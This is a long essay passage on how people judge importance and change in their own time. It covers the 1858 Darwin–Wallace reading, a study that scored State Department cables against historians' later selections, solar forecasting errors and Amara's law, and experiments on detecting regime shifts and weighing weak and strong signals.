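On 1 July 1858 the Linnean Society, a London society of naturalists, heard papers by Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace on natural selection. The society's president, Thomas Bell, was in the chair, according to the proceedings on Darwin Online. In his review of the year the following May, Bell said it had brought none of the "striking discoveries which at once revolutionise, so to speak, the department of science". According to the Linnean Society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species"* (2018), Bell had no inkling of what had begun.

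Bell may have understood that the papers were important. He opposed evolution, and the Wallace Fund's *Today is the 159th Anniversary of the reading* (2017) argues that he probably meant the remark as a slight. Other people did notice the papers. Several popular magazines reprinted them in full or in part, and the young naturalist Alfred Newton stayed up late reading them and found a simple solution to difficulties that had troubled him for months. Darwin's friend Joseph Hooker, who had helped to present the papers, recalled that the subject was "too novel and too ominous" for opponents to attack immediately, and that members talked it over afterwards "with bated breath".

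Bell's remark can also be defended more literally. The *famous Linnean Society meeting* (2022) argues that the papers proposed natural selection but contained little about the origin of new species, so historians may need to reassess his address. Bell spoke only of discoveries that revolutionise a science "at once", and the upheaval in biology came after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* later in 1859.

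Bell may therefore have overlooked the discovery, snubbed it or described its immediate effect correctly. A large archive of ordinary messages is better evidence of how often contemporaries miss what matters than one famous remark is.

### Scoring the cables

*Predicting history* (Risi et al., 2019) analyzes 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973, when the department began storing them electronically, to 1979. Most concern routine business, such as officials' travel schedules and embassy social functions.

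The diplomats did not record how important they expected historians to find each cable, so the researchers estimated it from 22 pieces of information attached to the cables, such as how secret they were. A cable scored higher if, for example, its author had labelled it "Cherokee", which reserved it for the president or the secretary of state. It scored lower if its labels marked it as administrative or routine. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables, and the researchers used their readings to set the points for each label.

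The researchers took the later judgement from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series in which State Department historians publish important documents decades after the events. By law, the series must be a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" account of American foreign policy. The historians had selected 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,130.

Eight of the ten cables with the highest scores concerned major events of the time, such as the Iranian Revolution, the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia and the civil war in El Salvador.

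### What a flag was worth

Historians later selected 168 of the 321,654 cables from 1979, or about one in 1,900. The researchers set a cutoff and counted every cable that scored above it as flagged important by officials. Historians selected 17 of the 770 flagged cables. The flags had a precision of 2.2% (the share of flagged cables that historians selected) and a recall of 10.1% (the share of selected cables that were flagged). By this measure, officials overrated 753 cables (false positives) and missed 151 that historians later chose (false negatives).

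A flag was strong evidence that a cable would be selected, even though about 98% of flags were wrong. It raised a cable's chance of selection from 0.052% to 2.2%, about 42-fold. Officials flagged 10.1% of the selected cables and only 0.23% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 43. The estimate rests on only 17 cables, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 25-fold to 70-fold, but a 25-fold increase would still be strong evidence.

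The flags were mostly wrong because selected cables were so rare. If historians had selected one cable in twenty and officials had been just as good at telling them apart, about 69% of the flags would have been correct. Similarly, the score separated selected cables from others well when the researchers used equal numbers of each, and did steadily worse as they added more ordinary cables.

The highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to be selected later than the lowest-scoring ones. That difference is more than forty times the average cable's chance of selection across all seven years, which was less than 0.1 percent. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) nevertheless calls the link between score and selection weak, because the difference was only four points.

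The absence of a flag was much less informative, lowering the chance of selection only from 0.052% to 0.047%. A reader who assumed that an unflagged cable was unimportant would nearly always have been right, but the same assumption about a randomly chosen cable would have been right almost as often.

### A model with hindsight

Risi and Sharma also tested how well an observer could predict historians' selections with far more information than the officials' labels contain. They trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including which ones historians had selected, then had it predict the selections for 1979. The model used the cables' labels and their text, which a separate program had sorted into 500 topics. It combined many small decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the earlier ones.

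| 1979 cables | Officials' score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 17 | 27 |
| False positives | 753 | 173 |
| Selected cables missed, out of 168 | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| Chance of selection without a flag | 0.047% | 0.044% |

The model was much more precise than the officials' score, but it still missed five out of every six selected cables. The officials correctly flagged 17 and the model 27, but only three were the same, so together they found 41 of the 168. A cable's topic affected the model's ranking more than its secrecy did. The model ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although American diplomats in Baghdad had sent it without marking it urgent.

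Some of the model's false positives may not have been mistakes. Several cables often dealt with the same negotiation, and the historians had no reason to print them all. The researchers read the 173 false positives and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as the correct flags. Counting these as correct would raise the precision to 55%. But precision hardly changed when they compared the wording of flagged cables with that of those the historians selected and loosened the standard for a match. The paper gives no similar count for the officials' 753 false positives, some of which may also have been about the right events.

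Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was substantially correct, but their model is a rough stand-in for his Chronicler. It was trained on selections that historians made decades later, which nobody in 1979 could have known. But it had only the contents of the cables, while the Chronicler knows everything that happens as it happens. The model's misses show that the task is hard, though a better-informed observer might have missed fewer.

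### Did the officials exaggerate?

Connelly told Scientific American that he thinks there is "a kind of narcissism of the present" and that he was struck by how often sports fans call something "one for the history books". The officials' false positives outnumber their misses five to one, which seems to support him, but this imbalance follows from the researchers' cutoff.

The researchers flagged 770 cables, 602 more than the 168 historians selected, so false positives outnumbered misses by 602 (753 to 151). If they had flagged only 168, the numbers of false positives and misses would have been equal whatever the officials believed, because each wrong flag would have left one selected cable unflagged. The researchers chose the cutoff that best balanced precision and recall. A higher cutoff would have produced fewer false positives and more misses.

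With a strict cutoff, the absence of a flag means almost nothing, but with a looser one it can be quite informative. According to Scientific American, the researchers tuned the model to discard 96% of the cables while keeping 80% of those that historians selected. At that setting, a flag raises a cable's chance of selection only about 20-fold, but the absence of one cuts that chance to about a fifth of what it was.

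We can't tell whether the diplomats exaggerated the importance of their cables, because nobody asked them how many they expected historians to select. They marked cables as secret or urgent to tell colleagues how to handle them, and a message can need careful handling without being historic. The two highest-scoring false positives, for example, reported highly sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Some urgent cables may have become unimportant because somebody dealt with the problem in time, as in the preparedness paradox. The study is therefore good evidence that officials could tell important cables from unimportant ones better than chance, but poor evidence that they thought too highly of their own time.

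### Who decides what was important

The study treats the historians' selection as the right answer. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who was not involved, pointed out to Scientific American that the selection depended on the subjective judgement of a few people. The series covers American foreign policy, so a cable about something that later transformed medicine or farming might not qualify. The historians probably did not read all two million cables. If they looked first at those that officials had marked secret or urgent, the flags would seem to predict history better than they did, because they would have influenced which cables the historians saw.

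Risi and Sharma ask how far scholars agree about which records are historic, but they did not test this. The level of agreement limits how well anyone could have predicted which records historians would select. If two teams of historians shared only half their selections, someone who predicted one team's list perfectly would still miss half of the other's.

Historians could test some of their judgements by writing down what they expect unopened archives to contain, stating how confident they are, and checking when the documents come out, as Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues propose in *Predicting the Past* (2025). They also suggest tournaments in which historians guess the contents of newly released papers. They cite one historian's mistaken conclusion that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped being an issue in 1940. Later archival work showed that the debts caused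 friction for decades afterwards, and Britain still hasn't paid them.

Gill and colleagues report no results from such a test, so they can't say how reliable historians are. They also focus on what happened, whereas the cable study depends on what historians consider important. Two historians who agree on every fact can still disagree about what is important, and opinions change as society does. One of the selected cables belonged to a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and labeled as administrative, and the model gave it the second-lowest score of any selected cable. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

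## Solar power forecasts and Amara's law

Solar power forecasts are easier to check than judgments about which diplomatic cables mattered, because the world's annual installations are on record. Energy forecasters have also published their expectations for decades, so their errors are easy to find. Their record is a good test of Amara's law, the saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

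### Where the saying comes from

In his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider repeated "a modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* prints his sentence below the usual wording of the law. It credits that wording to Roy Amara in 1978 but doesn't name a speech or publication.

Amara spent 18 years at the Stanford Research Institute and in 1970 became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit research group, according to Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008). The journalist Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says it is not clear when or in what context Amara made the remark now known as Amara's law. Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, told Ridley that Amara had first expressed the idea long before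 they met, and guessed that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Bill Gates gave his own version, with two years as the short run and ten as the long run, in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to the quotations site WIST (2023).

Licklider's and Gates's versions are in print, but the evidence for Amara's is mostly his colleagues' memories. If Saffo's earliest date is right, Licklider could have been quoting Amara, though there is no evidence that he was. Saffo adds that vaguer forms of the idea go back to the early 1900s, and that Amara considered it an observation and was uncomfortable having a law named after him.

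### How both halves could be true

Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 unit and grows by 40% a year, so that after *t* years it has gained 1.4^*t* − 1 units. An enthusiast expects it to gain 3 units every year. A cautious forecaster sees it gain 0.4 units in the first year and expects the same gain every year.

| Year | Enthusiast's forecast | Cautious forecast | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
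| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 4 | 27.9 |
| 15 | 45 | 6 | 154.6 |

The enthusiast's forecast is too high for just over ten years and then much too low, which matches Amara's law, while the cautious forecast is never too high. Both forecasters show exponential growth bias, as people did with Covid-19, but this bias produces only the later underestimate. The early overestimate also requires the forecaster to start with an exaggerated idea of the early years.

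The more the enthusiast exaggerates the yearly growth, the later the forecast goes from too high to too low. Someone who expected 1 unit a year would be too low within six years, while someone who expected 10 would still be too high after fourteen. The law also holds only if the growth lasts. If the technology's effect stopped growing at 20 units, the enthusiast's forecast would be too high at every date.

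The economist Shane Greenstein explained the enthusiast's two mistakes in a 2026 column for *IEEE Micro*, also posted on his blog, Digitopoly, as *Amara's Law*. Engineers develop a product in a laboratory, where the problem is well defined. Customers then have to fit it into organisations with purchasing rules, incompatible equipment, untrained staff and settled routines. MP3 compression made music files small enough to send over the internet, but at first there were no licensing agreements or payment systems for selling them. VideaHealth made software that finds cavities in X-rays, but it won dentists over with a coloured overlay they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling.

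Greenstein argues that people solve these problems in the long run, as thousands of firms try things out and copy whatever works. Subscription streaming, for example, emerged after years of lawsuits over music files and reorganised the whole music industry. He argues that nobody in 1995 could have designed the internet of 2025 because the necessary knowledge did not exist in any one place. He thinks technologists make both mistakes because they think about the technology but not the economy it has to enter.

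The first half of this explanation is more convincing than the second. Organisations nearly always take time to adapt, so people who forget this will expect too much too soon. But if nobody can foresee what thousands of firms will come up with, long-run forecasts could be wrong in either direction. Greenstein's long-run examples turn out bigger than expected because he chose technologies that succeeded.

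### Solar installations

The best-known solar forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. In the baseline scenario of the 2018 edition, yearly installations would fall steadily to 90 gigawatts in 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach theirs only in strong sunshine.) The world installed about 690 gigawatts in 2025, more than seven times the forecast for 2035, according to IEA research programme figures in Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026).

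The 2018 edition was typical. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, plots the IEA's successive projections on one chart, which the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, finds puzzling. Every year the IEA raised its starting point to match the panels people had installed, then projected roughly constant installations from there. One miss could be bad luck, but errors in the same direction in every edition are evidence of a problem with the method, and the IEA was slow to act on that evidence.

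The IEA can answer that its baseline scenario shows what would follow from governments' stated policies, and that governments later did more. This is a fair defence, particularly of the early editions, but it does not explain other groups' low projections. The environmental group Greenpeace wanted solar power to succeed, yet its projections were also consistently too low, according to a Carbon Brief guest post by an author of a 2017 analysis in *Nature Energy*.

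The defence is also weaker for the IEA's five-year forecasts of renewable energy, because policy has less time to change. In 2016 the climate news site Carbon Brief found that these forecasts consistently showed growth dropping in the first year and staying at the lower rate, although growth had increased in every year of the previous decade. In 2021 the IEA raised its forecast of wind and solar growth by another 25%, in a report covering only the next one or two years, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*.

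Under Amara's law, solar forecasts for the next year or two should be too high, but the IEA's were too low. The IEA resembles the cautious forecaster in the table, who is never too optimistic.

The IEA still expects annual additions of renewable capacity to stay roughly constant. In November 2026 it forecast that the world would add almost 4,800 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, as WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports. That is about 800 a year. Solar makes up about 3,600 of the 4,800 gigawatts, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). The IEA expects additions to fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 gigawatts, after 21 record years in a row, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). That implies about 824 gigawatts in 2025,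 slightly more than the yearly average the IEA forecasts for 2026 to 2031.

This time the forecasters have better grounds for expecting a pause. China installed about 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 its installations fell by 55% compared with a year earlier, after it replaced fixed tariffs with compulsory auctions. The IEA calculates that more than 90% of Chinese manufacturers of solar components are losing money. No technology grows exponentially for ever, so forecasts of flat installations will eventually be right, but nobody can yet tell whether they are right about 2026.

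### Solar costs

Forecasters made a similar mistake about the price of solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examines 2,905 projections, reported by nine research teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. A system that cost £100 in 2010 would have cost £77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and at least £54 in every projection, but the actual cost was about £20.

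The teams used large models that combine the economy, energy and climate. Modellers call the results "projections" because they are not meant as forecasts. But governments use such results to decide how to cut emissions, and a model in which solar panels stay expensive will favour other technologies.

Part of the error came from limits that modellers added by hand. Many of the models use Wright's law, which says that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its total production doubles. In a model that chooses the cheapest energy, building panels makes them cheaper, which leads the model to build more. To stop the model from building solar farms impossibly fast, modellers cap the speed of construction or set a minimum cost. Every such limit makes solar power look worse, and Way and colleagues show that real costs have repeatedly fallen below these minimums. A forecast published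 in 2010 that simply applied Wright's law was far closer to the 2020 cost than the forecasts from any of the models or the IEA.

A forecaster who knew only that solar was an energy technology could reasonably have had low expectations for it. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies stays roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, and capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. But by 2010 forecasters knew that solar costs had been falling for half a century, so the base rate for technologies in general added little to what they could learn from solar's own record.

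Experts made the same mistake as the models. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts starting from earlier years. Some forecasts came from experts, and others from Wright's law or a constant yearly rate of decline. The formulas did better than the experts, but all methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that a formula fitted to earlier data would miss. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a research institute's account of the study, Meng and colleagues caution that the study covers one period and technologies whose progress is correlated. The six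 results are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

Experts also tend to be too sure of themselves. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that outcomes too often fall outside the ranges experts give. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gave Quartz a social explanation for why experts underestimate cost declines. He said they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will drop 80% in ten years, although solar costs had done that. Macaulay had the same worry in 1830 about his predictions for 1930. An expert who expects an 80% fall may publish a smaller one, so published forecasts may understate what experts believe.

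The models may still be too pessimistic. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares about 570 projections from 13 models with its own forecasts, and 85% of the projections are above its median. Future costs are unknown, so the new forecasts could instead be too low. But many of the projections also overstate what solar power costs now, so those modellers have failed to notice a change that has already happened.

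### Technologies that disappointed for longer

In the 1970s nuclear energy was growing about as fast as solar power has grown recently, according to Way and colleagues. A forecaster who extrapolated that growth would have greatly overestimated nuclear output in the long run, because building costs rose and output levelled off. People who expected in 1954 that electricity would become "too cheap to meter" were wrong about both the next ten years and the next seventy.

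*We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, by the statistician Andrew Gelman, collects goals that turned out to be much harder than people thought around 1970. The first suggestions, from Mark Palko, include curing cancer, fusion power and artificial intelligence. In artificial intelligence, the economist Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy 2016). In 1964 the US National Institutes of Health started a programme to put an artificial heart into a human by the end of the decade, but missed the target.

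Palko thinks that earlier successes misled people. Doctors had defeated polio, so cancer seemed likely to follow. Engineers had needed only about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor that fitted in a submarine, so a fusion reactor seemed likely to come soon after the hydrogen bomb. People thought a long period of rapid progress was beginning when it was nearly over. The IEA's forecasters made the opposite mistake about solar power, predicting every year that its growth would end the following year.

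Gelman asked readers for disappointments, so his list can't show how common they are. Some readers also named developments that exceeded expectations. Harvests grew faster than people had feared, and Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, lasted about fifty years instead of five.

### When the long run begins

A defender of Amara's law could say that fusion is not a counterexample because its long run has not arrived. This reply is sometimes right. One of Gelman's readers put gene therapy on the list, complaining that there was still no cure for sickle cell anaemia although scientists had known its cause for more than sixty years. In 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved a gene-editing treatment for the disease. But if the long run has no end date, late successes can confirm the law and nothing can refute it.

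Amara's wording gives no time spans, and the versions that do contradict each other. According to Licklider's maxim, people expect too little of the next five or ten years. Ridley says that we expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little in its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. An eight-year forecast should therefore be too low by Licklider's rule and too high by Ridley's. In Gates's version, ten-year forecasts are too low and two-year forecasts too high. The IEA's forecasts fit the ten-year claim but not the two-year one.

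Even with fixed dates, someone has to choose the year to count from. One of Ridley's examples is a 1791 poem by the physician Erasmus Darwin about steam driving barges, cars and flying chariots. By 1814, when George Stephenson was building his first locomotive, people generally considered the steam locomotive a failure. Ridley's rule fails if the count starts with the poem, because expectations were still too high after 23 years, but it holds if the count starts with Richard Trevithick's locomotive of 1802, because only 12 years had passed.

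The law also doesn't specify whose expectations count. Another of Gelman's readers listed cheap solar and wind power among the hopes of around 1970 that had proved too optimistic. Those hopes, followed by the IEA's overly low forecasts, fit Amara's law, but the hopes and the forecasts mostly came from different people. In hindsight, a disagreement between optimists and pessimists, each wrong for a time, would look the same as a bias that everybody shares.

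Testing the law properly would require a list of promising technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, along with people's forecasts for fixed dates. Way and colleagues' formula for predicting costs has passed a similar test, with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, each made using only the data available at its starting date. But that test did not measure what people expected.

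Without such a test, the law is a poor reason to expect much of a technology that has disappointed so far. Suppose that 10 of 100 much-hyped technologies eventually change the world, and that 9 of those 10 disappoint in their first decade, as do 85 of the other 90. A technology that disappoints in its first decade then has a 9 in 94 chance of changing the world, or 9.6%, compared with 10% at the start. Its cost trend is more informative, since steadily falling costs distinguished solar power from nuclear energy when both were growing fast.

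## Experiments on noticing that conditions have changed

Nobody can say exactly what the International Energy Agency should have forecast for solar power, because nobody knew the chance that growth would stop in a given year. Psychologists avoid this problem by drawing coloured balls or chips from containers they have filled themselves. They know the chances, so they can compare people's answers with the one Bayes' rule gives.

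### Conservatism and jumping to conclusions

In the 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards concluded from experiments that people revise their beliefs too little, a tendency he called conservatism. In his best-known example, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and another is 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight reds and four blues. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is about 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 70/30, or about 2.3, and each blue chip divides them by the same number, so eight reds and four blues have the same effect as four reds, which makes the odds about 30 to 1.

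In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported the opposite error. People drew strong conclusions from very small samples because they judged a sample by how closely it resembled what they had in mind.

Tversky and Dale Griffin reconciled the two findings in 1992 by distinguishing the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). A glowing reference from someone who praises everybody has high strength and low weight. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, explain the idea with a coin that lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Four heads in five flips is a surplus of three heads over tails, which makes it 93% likely that the coin favours heads. With 32 heads in 60 flips, the surplus is four, which makes it 97% likely, the same as for the eight red chips in twelve. Yet people find four heads in five more convincing.

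When people judge from a series of flips whether a coin is biased, they notice the proportion of heads and pay too little attention to the number of flips. So they overreact to small, lopsided samples and underreact to large, mixed ones. Most studies that found conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, used large samples, while most that found people jumping to conclusions used small ones.

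### A swapped urn

In those experiments the bag or the coin stays the same throughout. Massey and Wu wanted to know how well people notice when it changes. They begin with two companies that misjudged whether their industry was changing. In the late 1970s the American bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad. It lost its leading position as a result, and the mistake contributed to its bankruptcy. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese manufacturers starting to make computer chips with X-rays, decided that the industry was changing permanently, and shifted a lot of money to the new method, but the industry did not change. Since it is easy to find stories of people missing a real change and of people seeing one that isn't there, Massey and Wu ran an experiment.

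They used two urns with mirrored contents, such as one with 60% red balls and one with 60% blue balls. The computer starts by drawing from the mostly red urn. Before every draw it may swap in the mostly blue one, with a probability *q* that the subjects know, and once it has done so it never swaps back. Subjects see the balls but not the urn, and after each ball they estimate the chance that the swap has happened. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

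new odds = likelihood ratio × (old odds + *q*) / (1 − *q*)

The fraction accounts for the chance that the computer swapped the urns just before this draw, and the likelihood ratio accounts for the ball's colour. With 60/40 urns, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, for a blue ball and 40/60 for a red one. With 90/10 urns, the ratios are 9 and 1/9. The odds start at zero, so with 60/40 urns and a *q* of 2%, a blue ball on the first draw gives odds of 1.5 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.03, a 3% chance that the urns have been swapped.

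| Blue balls in a row | 60/40 urns, *q* = 2% | 90/10 urns, *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 2 | 7% | 92% |
| 3 | 13% | 99% |

Someone who sees three blue balls in both situations and says 55% each time has overreacted badly with the 60/40 urns and underreacted badly with the 90/10 urns.

Massey and Wu expected people to make a milder version of this mistake, which they call system neglect. People who make it respond mainly to the signals (the colours of the balls) and too little to the system that produced them (the contents of the urns and the chance of a swap). If people do this, overreaction should be worst where change is rare and the signals are noisy, and underreaction should be worst where change is common and the signals are precise.

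### Three experiments

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 sequences of ten balls. The urns were 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10, and *q* was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The urns' contents and the value of *q* stayed on the screen throughout, and subjects earned more the closer their estimates came to what had happened.

After a blue ball, the typical subject raised the estimate by 8 percentage points, whereas applying Bayes' rule to the subject's previous estimate would have raised it by 16. A red ball is evidence that nothing has changed and should have lowered the estimate by about 3 points, but subjects usually left it unchanged. They underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations of urns and *q*.

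The size of the shortfall varied broadly as Massey and Wu had predicted. With 90/10 urns and a *q* of 20%, a blue ball typically raised estimates by 12 points instead of 23. With 60/40 urns and a *q* of 2%, it typically raised them by 2 points instead of about 6. The shortfall in points was much larger with the 90/10 urns, but subjects made about half the correct adjustment with those urns and only about 40% of it with the 60/40 urns, so these two results alone would be poor evidence of system neglect.

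The better evidence comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the estimates, which lets a ball affect subjects more or less than it should. Subjects treated a blue ball as if its likelihood ratio were about 2.1 for 60/40 urns, where the true ratio is 1.5; 2.8 for 75/25 urns, where it is 3; and 5.5 for 90/10 urns, where it is 9. They took the contents of the urns into account, but much too little. They also acted as if a swap were about 1.7 times as likely as it really was when *q* was 2%, and half as likely when *q* was 20%.

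Random slips could produce some of this pattern, because when the right answer is 99%, almost any slip is downwards and looks like underreaction. For the second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences whose right answers were all near 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, a swap is 41% likely after three red balls and then three blue ones from 60/40 urns with a *q* of 5%. It is also 41% likely after red, red, blue, red, blue, red from 80/20 urns with a *q* of 15%. Only the first sequence looks like a change. Subjects gave higher estimates for striking sequences from urns that made a change unlikely than for dull sequences from urns that made it likely, which random slips would not explain.

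The third experiment asked 50 students to predict the colour of the next ball and paid them nine cents for each correct prediction. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for someone using Bayes' rule. Massey and Wu also calculated the probability that a swap had already happened when each student first predicted blue. It averaged 11% where change was rarest and the signals noisiest, and 90% where change was most common and the signals most precise.

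The 90% exaggerates the students' slowness. It would seem ideal to first predict blue when the probability reaches 50%, but with 90/10 urns and a *q* of 20%, one blue ball takes the probability from a little over 20% to more than 75%, so even a perfect reasoner would first predict blue at 75% or above. The 11% isn't distorted in this way, because with 60/40 urns the probability rises in small steps.

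### What the pattern leaves open

Massey and Wu stress that system neglect implies people will underreact more in some conditions than in others, but doesn't imply that they will underreact or overreact overall. In their experiments, subjects who estimated probabilities underreacted in almost every condition, while those who predicted colours changed their predictions 42% more often than they would have if they had followed Bayes' rule.

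Massey and Wu suggest that the form of the answer made the difference. People who give a probability can start from their previous number and adjust it, usually too little, while people who must say red or blue have no number to adjust and may simply follow the last ball. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found a similar split when participants had the same information for both tasks. Participants underreacted when they judged which underlying state had produced the signals, and overreacted when they revised their forecasts of future outcomes.

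These laboratory results complicate any comparison between normalcy bias and chronocentrism. Deciding whether a turning point is under way is a judgment about an underlying state, while predicting next year's solar installations is a forecast of an outcome. If the results hold outside the laboratory, the same person could be too slow to accept that a period is unusual and too quick to change a forecast after one surprising number.

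### Practice

Subjects in the first experiment got a new pair of urns for every sequence, which may have kept them from learning how any one pair behaved. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), each of 240 students instead kept one kind of urn and one value of *q* for 20 sequences, and after every sequence the computer showed whether and when the swap had happened.

Students earned $11.05 on average, while they would have earned $12.95 by following Bayes' rule and $8.00 by always answering 50%. Practice helped only modestly. Earnings relative to Bayes' rule improved for 55% of the students, close to what chance would produce, and most of the clear improvement came with 90/10 urns. In the last four sequences, 40 of the 48 comparisons between conditions still matched the predictions of system neglect.

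The students could easily have come close to Bayes' rule by adding a fixed number of points for each blue ball and subtracting a fixed number for each red one, as long as the numbers suited the urns. With 60/40 urns and a *q* of 2%, a blue ball should add about 5 points. With 90/10 urns and a *q* of 20%, it should add about 58. A student who adds 25 points in both cases will overreact with the 60/40 urns and underreact with the 90/10 urns.

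Li and colleagues attribute the slow learning to inconsistent feedback. The adjustments that would have earned most on one sequence often did badly on another. With 75/25 urns and a *q* of 10%, the best adjustments for one sequence produced results ranging from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents on the others. A student who adjusted after each result was therefore often responding to chance. Students improved more where the feedback was consistent.

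Li and colleagues point out that the feedback in their experiments was at least immediate and clear, which is rare outside a laboratory. Someone who misjudged a pandemic or a new technology may wait decades for the next comparable case, and then find that the best response to the last one no longer works. Health experts who reasoned from SARS in early 2020 had this problem.

### Weak and strong signals

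Edwards's conservatism long seemed the general rule in such experiments. In a 2019 survey, the economist Daniel Benjamin called underreaction "by far the dominant direction of bias". But of the studies he covered that gave people a single signal of this kind, none used one weaker than a ball from a 60/40 urn. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suspected that experimenters had found underreaction partly because they had left out weak signals.

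In one experiment, 500 people each saw a single playing card from one of two decks, each equally likely. One deck had more spades, the other had more diamonds by the same margin, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The decks ranged from almost evenly mixed to about 95% one suit. Participants treated very weak signals as if they were more than twice as informative as they were, and very strong signals as if they were about two-thirds as informative. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the more common suit made up 64% of the deck.

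Augenblick and colleagues measure the strength of a signal, *S*, by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. On average, participants behaved as if the strength were 0.88 × *S*^0.76. Converted back into probabilities, that formula gives these answers:

| Share of the favoured suit | Correct answer | Answer implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% | 64% |
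| 75% | 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% |

The overreaction is tiny in percentage points, since taking a signal to be twice as strong as it is does little harm if the signal carries almost no information. It could matter to somebody who sees hundreds of weak signals, because small excesses in the same direction add up. But Augenblick and colleagues found that participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, as Griffin and Tversky would have predicted.

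Their explanation is that people usually know which conclusion a piece of news supports but not how strongly. A spade favours the deck with more spades, but working out how strongly takes some arithmetic when a deck has 337 or 1,665 cards. People make a rough guess and, because they don't quite trust it, move it towards a middling strength, which is too high for weak news and too low for strong news. The bias was larger among participants who were less consistent, less practised or worse at a short reasoning test, which fits this explanation. But people do notice when a signal is worthless, and 96% answered exactly 50% when both decks were identical.

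A second experiment, in which the card came from one of two, three or four equally likely decks, gave the same result. A more natural experiment, in which 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after particular baskets, showed the same pattern. Fans overreacted to baskets early in the game, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the last quarter, which are much stronger evidence.

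Augenblick and colleagues then studied people with real money at stake, using prices from a sports betting market and from options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Nobody knows the right probabilities in such markets, so they used a test that doesn't require them. Suppose a market gives a team a 50% chance of winning. Once the result is known, that chance becomes 0% or 100%. If it moves there in one step, the square of the change is 0.25. If it moves there in several steps, Bayesian reasoning implies that the squares of the changes should still add up to 0.25 on average. A higher average total means that prices swing back and forth too much, and a lower one means that they move too little.

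In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak evidence about it. Close to the outcome, when news was strong evidence, prices moved by about the right amount or too little. Option prices made this switch about two weeks before the contracts expired. Using time as a stand-in for the strength of news is a weakness, since other things also change as a deadline approaches. The experiments don't have this weakness, though their participants had much less to lose.

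### Baselines that move

In urn experiments, the screen shows subjects the old proportions, but people living through a slow change have to remember the old conditions. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly Americans forget what weather used to be normal.

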